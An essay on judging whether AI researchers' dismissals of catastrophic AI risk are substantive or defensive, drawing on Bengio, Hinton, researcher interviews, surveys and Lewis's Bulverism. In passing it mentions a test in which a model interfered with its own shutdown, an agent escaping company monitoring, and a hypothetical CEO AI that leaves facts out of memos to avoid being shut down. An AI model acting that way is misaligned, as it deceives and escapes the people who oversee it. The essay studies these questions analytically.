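In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio described how he had once dismissed the danger. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument, but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He thinks that the argument is painful to accept because it makes researchers question the value of their work, and that human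 nature leads them to take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME that the experience was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

Bengio's essay also contains a more ordinary explanation, which is that the risk had seemed remote. Until ChatGPT appeared, he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. By August 2023 he was 90% confident that it would take between 5 and 20 years. Someone who had ignored the risk only because it seemed remote would have changed his mind at the same time. Bengio's first reaction to ChatGPT was to look for its failures. This may have been defensive, but a good scientist would also do it with an impressive new system.

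A convert's account of his former motives is useful evidence but not very reliable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave wrong explanations for their own choices. Converts may also be tempted to attribute their old view to psychology and their new one to evidence. Someone who left AI safety work because he came to think the danger was exaggerated might say, just as sincerely, that he used to believe in it because all his friends did. Bengio acknowledges that biases probably still affect his thinking, and he writes about his love for his young grandchild, which gives him an emotional reason to take the danger seriously.

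Records from the time are more reliable than memory. Bengio's careful summary of the 2019 Facebook thread about Russell's coffee robot supports his claim that he understood the argument, but it doesn't show why he continued his research as before.

Geoffrey Hinton has said less about his earlier motives. He left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. That concerns what he felt free to say, which may differ from what he believed. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The excuse may have helped him live with regret, but the reason he gave the newspaper for not worrying sooner was that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

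### Companies and universities

The 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues provide evidence about groups. Some participants said that discussing an intelligence explosion at a university could bring ridicule or cost funding. One professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia" but apparently didn't share much of it, and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. The participant who mentioned losing funding worked at a leading AI company and may have been describing other people's fears.

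Academics also have reasons for their scepticism. Field and colleagues connect it with decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and with peer review, which rewards criticism. Kunda describes experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they knew, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements to others. A sceptical seminar may therefore make people more careful as well as more conformist.

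At the leading companies, by contrast, participants said that managers raised the subject themselves. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists the participants' explanations for the split: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, staff there have watched progress exceed expectations, and companies that answer to investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate. None of these explanations involves academics protecting the worth of their work. Unfamiliarity may also contribute, since one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

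The people building the most capable systems were more worried than the academics, which counts against the simplest version of the identity hypothesis. Six participants also feared that people would lose their jobs or relevance to automated research. One professor expected companies to need fewer researchers and said, "You become irrelevant." That prospect directly threatens a researcher's identity, but it did not lead these participants to deny the danger.

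Group loyalty fits the split better. An employee who thinks the danger is nonsense may find it awkward to say so if the chief executive often talks about the danger. But the same split could arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 of 100 university researchers believe that AI will soon improve itself. If half of the believers and a tenth of the others take jobs at AI companies, believers will make up 10 of the 18 who leave (56%) and 10 of the 82 who stay (12%). Finding out whether a workplace changes people's views would require surveying the same researchers before they applied for such jobs and again a year or two after they moved.

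### Two researchers with the same answer

Even how researchers respond to new evidence may not show what motivates them. Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI would resist correction, and both read about a test in which a model interfered with its own shutdown.

Ana has reviewed many similar papers and thinks that contrived instructions often produce such results. She considers this result only 1.2 times as likely if advanced AI would resist correction as if it wouldn't, so her estimate rises to about 12%. Ben would normally have considered it four times as likely and raised his estimate to 31%. But he has spent his career on these models and the result alarms him, so he searches for flaws, finds the same contrived instructions, and also ends up at 12%.

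Ana and Ben give the same objection, which may be correct, and the same number. Only Ben's reasoning was motivated, but nobody could tell that from their answers.

James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this criticism of research on climate change beliefs in 2019, arguing that people who want to be accurate may seem biased because they trust different sources. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that many experiments on political reasoning don't solve the problem. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people evidence that either suits or challenges their politics. But people with different politics usually start with different beliefs about the subject, and those beliefs could explain their reactions.

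Kunda already recognized this difficulty in 1990. In a 1965 study, smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking, but they may already have thought smoking was safer. Kunda tried to avoid this problem in her caffeine study by comparing men and women. If both had similar beliefs about caffeine, only the threat to women's health could explain why heavy consumption affected women's responses but not men's. The comparison is clever, but women may have heard more about the risks to women beforehand.

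No comparison of this kind exists for AI researchers. Computer vision researchers and safety researchers differ in their training, reading and friends as well as in what they have to lose, and any of these could explain why one is less worried than another.

### Incentives on both sides

It is easy to find an incentive for almost any opinion about AI risk.

| Group | Incentive to play the risk down | Incentive to play it up |
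|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Colleagues may think them foolish, and the public may turn against their field | Warnings attract attention and may attract grants for safety research |
| AI company staff | Regulation or a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares | Warnings can make the company's products seem powerful |
| Safety organisations | Cautious claims may get a better hearing from sceptical officials | Their grants and jobs depend on people taking the risk seriously |

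A critic who attributes a safety researcher's worry to her salary, or a company engineer's confidence to his shares, would have to show that the incentive is strong enough to change what people believe. Many safety researchers could probably earn more by building AI, and people who already think the risk is high are more likely to choose safety work.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies seemed to go against their own interests by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Field put the number at 1,224 in August. The signatories, who included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wrote of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that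 development.

A slowdown could cost such people a lot of money, but signing probably carried little risk for them. They asked for the means to slow down, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of them as saying "they don't want a pause". Two of the employers also approved. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed that development might need pacing and that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, so signing may have taken more courage there.

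An employee can also support a collective slowdown while opposing one at their own company alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company may do better by continuing, whatever its rivals do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. A rule that applied to every company would let the leaders keep their lead.

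The signatures don't show how worried each person was, either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Nobody has reported how many employees read the statement and decided not to sign. The signatures do show that people can build AI for a living and still publicly accept that it could escape human control.

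### Why Dietterich declined a survey

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the questions and declined, telling Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

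Dietterich, a senior figure in the field, called questions about whether AI might cause human extinction "doomer" questions and gave no estimate. Someone who believes the identity hypothesis could see this as avoidance, but he also gave specific reasons. Some questions told respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every possible task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

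Dietterich's complaint about the survey is partly right. A question that begins "if people build such machines" doesn't commit respondents to expecting them, and respondents can say elsewhere that they are unlikely. But readers easily miss the "if" when a headline reports the result. Apart from his doubt about step 1, the complaint doesn't address the six steps.

He also said he liked some of the questions, and he called for funding to assess each risk carefully. Someone trying to avoid the subject would be unlikely to ask for money to study it, so his objections are more likely to be substantive than defensive. A survey with wording he accepted would test this further.

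Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, didn't answer the same survey because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. In the data, she and Dietterich both count only as non-respondents.

Critics of the survey also questioned AI Impacts' motives, because organisations connected with effective altruism had helped to fund it. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, admitted that this suspicion was "probably hard to head off". She pointed to her essay on the weaknesses in the case for AI risk, which is better evidence of her motives than her funding is.

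### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have made AI researchers feel more or less threatened and then measured how they judge the risk argument. Field's small reading experiment varied the texts that people read, so it can't show whether people rejected a text because it threatened their identity, because it was weak, or because they had a good reason to.

The dissonance research that Kunda reviewed suggests a way to test whether professional identity drives some replies. Half of a group of machine learning researchers, chosen at random, would write briefly about something they value outside work, such as a friendship, to remind them that their worth doesn't depend on their research. The other half would write briefly about something that matters little to them. Everyone would then read and rate the same strong argument for AI risk, along with a deliberately bad one.

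If researchers reject the argument because it threatens their identity, those who wrote about something they value should rate the strong argument more highly than the control group does. The difference should be largest among people whose careers depend on making AI more capable. They should still reject the bad argument, because otherwise the exercise has only made them easier to persuade. Random assignment would give the two groups similar prior beliefs on average, and writing about a friendship gives people no information about AI. The experiment could therefore distinguish a group whose objections are defensive from one whose objections are substantive, although it couldn't identify any one person's motives.

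Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Field's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation), the researchers would need about 390 people in each group. At a 10% response rate, that would take roughly 8,000 invitations, well under half the number AI Impacts sent. If the groups didn't differ, the result would be hard to interpret unless the researchers had also checked that the writing task made people feel more secure.

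Safety researchers should take part in a matching experiment and read a strong argument that the risk is small. If writing about a friendship made them more receptive to the argument, professional identity would be affecting their judgement too.

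## How can an outsider tell a substantive objection from a defensive one?

An outsider who hears a researcher dismiss AI risk should first ask whether the reply gives a reason to doubt one of the six steps, and whether that reason is any good. The speaker's motive matters only if the outsider has to take the speaker's word for something. Motive is also much harder to judge than content. Ana and Ben reasoned differently but gave the same answer, so someone who heard only their replies could not tell the difference.

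### Bulver and the bank balance

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for the habit of assuming that opponents are wrong and explaining what made them so silly. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody. Lewis's rule was that you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is wrong".

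Lewis also imagined doing his accounts and concluding that he had a lot of money in the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum themselves, because studying his psychology can't settle the matter. It's worth asking how he went wrong only if they get a different answer. Lewis added that both sides of any dispute can use Bulver's tactic. Critics can say that researchers call AI safe only because they build it, and researchers can say that critics call it dangerous only because they're paid to worry, but neither accusation is a reason to doubt or believe any of the six steps.

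Bulverism is a form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves, even though a dream is poor evidence about a molecule.

Learning the origin of a belief can still matter, because it may remove a reason for holding the belief. If a clock is your only evidence that it is ten past three, and you learn that the clock has stopped, you have lost your evidence, but it may still be ten past three. Similarly, if a researcher would have called AI safe whatever the facts were, her opinion is no reason to believe either that it is safe or that it is unsafe.

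### Taking someone's word for it

In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI accepted that looking crankish is some evidence against an idea. But it said that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that appearances matter much less once you have heard the arguments. The same is true of motives if you can judge the arguments yourself, but an outsider often can't.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company says that its monitoring would catch any agent that tried to escape. An outsider who can't inspect the monitoring thinks there is a 50% chance this is true. If the researcher would say it 90% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, hearing it should raise the outsider's estimate to 82%. But if loyalty to the company would lead her to say it 95% of the time when it is true and 80% when it is false, the estimate should rise only to 54%.

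Motive matters a lot here, and just as much when a safety organisation reports alarming results that it can't publish. But an outsider would do better to ask for the test results, or for the opinion of someone with nothing to gain, than to speculate about the speaker's feelings.

### Six questions

An outsider who can talk to the speaker can ask:

1. Which step do you doubt, and why?
2. Can you state the argument in a way that its defenders would accept?
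3. What would you have to see to change your mind?
4. Would you accept evidence this weak if it pointed the other way?
5. How much less sure are you, now that this reason has failed?
6. What do you expect to happen, by when, and with what probability?

The answer to question 1 is enough to tell whether an objection is substantive. The other five questions help an outsider judge how much the speaker's view depends on evidence, which is only an indirect sign of motive. Any of the six can give the wrong result.

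One sign of a substantive objection is that it names the step in the argument it disputes. An outsider can't check "This is all overblown", but can check "customers won't buy systems that pursue long-term goals", because it is a claim about a market. Some people with sound objections can't name the step, though. An experienced engineer may have a well-founded feeling that a design won't work long before she can say why. It helps to offer such a person a few possibilities, such as "Do you doubt that people will build it, or that it would resist being turned off?" Naming a step at once isn't proof of a substantive objection either, since a well-rehearsed advocate can do it from practice alone.

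**Stating the argument.** In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which a person tries to pass for someone who holds the opposite view. If real believers can't pick out the impostor, the impostor understands the view. A simpler test in conversation is to ask a sceptic to summarise the risk argument, then ask someone who believes it whether the summary is fair. A sceptic who can't summarise it fairly may have rejected a different argument.

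The test should be about ideas, not vocabulary. According to *Interviews*, only 41% of the researchers Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment, but 30 of those who hadn't heard of it called the alignment argument valid at some point after Gates explained it. A skilled debater can also summarise a view perfectly without ever considering that it might be true.

People who warn of the risk can fail this test too. A commenter on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* had often asked people in AI safety what other AI researchers thought of their arguments. They usually had no clear idea and guessed that the researchers hadn't thought about it much. The transcripts showed the commenter that many had thought about it, and the commenter worried that the safety community was insular.

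**Changing one's mind.** Someone whose belief depends on evidence should be able to imagine evidence against it. Not everyone can do so on the spot, especially in the last five minutes of a call, and Lakatos thought even good physicists might fail. An advocate can also prepare an answer that commits them to nothing, such as "I'd worry if an AI killed a million people." This answers the question, but by then it would be too late to act on the evidence.

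An outsider can check whether a researcher holds different conclusions to the same standard. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people tend to ask "Can I believe it?" about conclusions they like and "Must I believe it?" about ones they don't. Suppose a researcher rejects a forecast of rapid progress because trends often level off, but is sure that alignment will be solved because safety methods have improved every year. She extrapolates the second trend but not the first. She may have a good reason for the difference, so the outsider should ask before accusing her of bias. In a short interview, she may judge only one kind of evidence, which leaves the outsider with nothing to compare it with.

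**Losing confidence.** As the three-failure calculation showed, a person who gives up a reason should usually become at least a little less confident. But small changes are hard to detect. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave a fairly optimistic estimate of 90% in an interview about AI risk. In the discussion of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he wrote that he might have said 80% or 95% at another time of day or with slightly different wording. If a person's estimates vary that much anyway, a listener can learn almost nothing from a move from 90% to 87%. The questioner may also be wrong that the reason has failed, and an advocate can say "Good point, I've updated" without having changed their mind.

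**A dated forecast** with a probability lets other people check the speaker later, when neither side can reinterpret what was said. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an alignment researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and of permanent human disempowerment at 85%. These figures are precise, but someone deciding what to do this decade needs a forecast that can be checked sooner. *The Problem*, which sets out the views of MIRI's researchers, gives a nearer date but no numerical probability. It states that they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

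### The milestones researchers named in 2025

In 22 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, participants discussed milestones and evidence that could change their minds, and coding ability came up most often.

- A researcher at a leading AI company was watching the length of task that AI can complete half the time, as measured by METR. He assumed that it would double about every four months and guessed that reaching 40-hour tasks would take five more doublings. That would be 20 months, or about the spring of 2027.
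- A doctoral student wanted to see an AI system propose a new method for the later stages of training and show that it worked on a large model. The student expected advances in AI research of roughly this kind within a year or two.
- A researcher at a non-profit organisation would be impressed if an AI system could train a smaller model almost entirely by itself, even if it often failed.
- A forecasting researcher thought it would be a sign of rapid progress if companies kept their most advanced systems largely for internal use.
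- Another company researcher named the point at which "we can't understand how the model works at all".

Two people who disagree about AI could probably agree on whether a system had trained a model by itself, but they might never agree on whether people understand a model "at all". One person treated this lack of understanding as a future milestone, but in 2022 the neuroscientist whom Gates interviewed already thought that researchers didn't understand what their algorithms were doing.

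The count of 22 out of 25 is not enough to show that those participants were open-minded, because the interviewers often asked directly what would change a participant's mind, and the count includes people who only named a milestone they expected. The subject was also AI that does AI research, not the whole risk argument. The published examples are mostly signs that progress is speeding up, which would help persuade a sceptic. But a worried participant should also be able to say what would be reassuring, such as several years in which AI systems wrote most of the code and research did not speed up.

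### Three remarks by one neuroscientist

Three remarks in *Interview with cvgig* show how to apply the questions. The same neuroscientist made all three, so they illustrate differences between replies, not between people.

The best is the remark that a curve which will later level off looks exponential at first. It gives a reason to doubt that current methods will lead to the AI in step 1, and the mathematics is sound. Take a quantity that starts at 1, nearly doubles in each period at first, and can never exceed 100:

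f(t) = 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 2⁻ᵗ).

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Growth with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 91 |

Anyone with slightly noisy data from the first three periods would struggle to tell the two apart. The remark doesn't show where the ceiling is, though, and AI could level off far above human ability.

The neuroscientist also did fairly well on the other questions. They guessed deep learning might be stuck in about ten years, around 2032, though they added, "But who knows." They also hoped general AI would arrive sooner than they expected, so the forecast doesn't look like wishful thinking. A late date might still have been convenient, since it gave them less reason to change what they worked on.

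A second remark, read on its own, contains no reason, forecast or checkable claim. Gates pointed out that DeepMind and OpenAI had achieved surprising results by making their systems bigger, and would probably continue to do so without understanding them. The neuroscientist replied, "I'm just skeptical, I guess." But the neuroscientist had given several reasons earlier in the interview, and went on to say that researchers who don't understand their systems will get very stuck if they hit a wall. An outsider who saw only this reply could easily have mistaken a tired moment for a refusal to think.

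The third remark, that the argument about shutdown is "very dependent on the objective function", is ambiguous. The neuroscientist may have meant that a system with a better goal would have no reason to avoid shutdown, which disputes step 4, or that sensible people would choose a better goal, which disputes step 3. The rest of the answer, about how simple goals go wrong in complex systems, sounds more like agreement. Gates could have cleared this up by asking whether a CEO AI that wanted only to make its employees happy would also leave inconvenient facts out of its memos. Such an AI might well do so, because being shut down would stop it from making anyone happy.

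The neuroscientist also said that "huge evidence of the near advent" of generally intelligent systems would make them much more concerned. This is a real answer, but they didn't say what would count as huge evidence, and Gates didn't ask.

### From bad answers to a probability

An invented example shows how an outsider might estimate whether a reply is defensive. Of 1,000 researchers who have dismissed the risk argument, 300 did so mainly to protect their identity, standing or interests. Of those 300, 70% can't name any evidence that would change their minds, compared with 35% of the others. After someone refutes one of their reasons, 60% of the defensive group stay exactly as confident as before, compared with 20% of the others.

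| Researchers who | Defensive | Others | Share defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed the argument | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Can't name mind-changing evidence | 210 | 245 | 46% |
| Also stay as confident, if the two signs are independent | 126 | 49 | 72% |
| Also stay as confident, if the two signs tend to occur together | 160 | 120 | 57% |

A researcher who can't name any evidence is still slightly more likely than not to have a reason other than defensiveness for the reply. If the researcher also shows the second sign, the probability of defensiveness rises to 72%, assuming that within each group, defensive or not, people who show one sign are no more likely to show the other. Even then, an outsider who called all 175 researchers with both signs defensive would be wrong about 49 of them.

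The signs probably aren't independent. Someone who has thirty seconds left on a video call, or who finds it hard to put thoughts into words, may fail both to think of any evidence and to reconsider their confidence. The outsider would then be counting the same cause twice. The last row keeps the overall rates the same, so 180 defensive researchers and 140 others stay just as confident, but most of these people also named no evidence. Both signs together then give only a 57% probability that a researcher is defensive.

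The result also depends on the starting figure. If only 10% of the replies were defensive to begin with, two independent signs would raise the probability to 40%, not 72%. The probability can also go down. Among researchers who can name evidence that would change their minds, the share who are defensive would fall from the original 30% to about 17%. Nobody has measured any of these rates in AI researchers, so an outsider can't justify a precise figure for anyone's motives.

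### The same questions for someone who is worried

David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, allowed Gates to publish his interview under his name (*Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates 2022). In it, he described a danger he had found in the work of several writers on AI safety: by the time people realise that systems they can't trust are making most of society's decisions, it will be "so devastating economically to turn off the total plug, that we can't do it". He thought there was little time left to prevent this.

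This is a reason to believe step 5, and it describes a mechanism that people can investigate. An economist could estimate what it would cost a country to switch off the AI systems its banks or hospitals use, and check whether that cost is rising.

Duvenaud did not give the best case against this view, such as the possibility that companies would keep backup systems, but Gates didn't ask him to. Duvenaud also didn't name any evidence that would change his mind. When Gates asked whether he expected the trend to reverse soon, Duvenaud said no. He then volunteered a hopeful sign, that more people had become sceptical of institutions since the COVID pandemic, but he expected any new institutions to develop similar problems in the long run.

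He seems weakest at applying one standard of evidence. He complained that journalists turn weak and heavily qualified findings about biased algorithms into strong headlines. But he also worried that societies could become permanent dictatorships, with or without AI, and his main example was North Korea, which had lasted about 70 years. Pointing to a dictatorship that survived leaves out the ones that fell. He acknowledged that such governments have so far tended to break down through incompetence, but feared that AI would make control easier.

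He did much better on forecasting. In February 2022 he guessed that within five or ten years, expensive AI systems could do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well compared with people. He thought that much cheaper computing would change everything quickly another five or ten years later. He called this the most likely timing, but said the real dates would probably be 10 or 20 years later and admitted he wasn't happy with the estimate. These forecasts cover only when capable AI will arrive. He gave no date or probability for the claim that people will be unable to afford to switch it off. Nobody in this exchange refuted any of his reasons, so we can't tell whether doing so would have changed his confidence.

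Duvenaud was also unusually frank that status was probably his main motive, and that he admired people in AI safety so much that he wanted to spend more time with them. These admissions don't prove that he worries about AI because his friends do, though Bulver would conclude that they did. People who admit such motives are probably more honest with themselves than people who don't, so an outsider who treats every admission as proof of bias will mostly end up dismissing candid people.

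Duvenaud's interview answers, like the neuroscientist's, were a first sketch. In 2025 he and five co-authors published a much fuller version of the argument in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Anyone who wants to know whether societies could lose the ability to switch AI off should test that version rather than the one he improvised for Gates.
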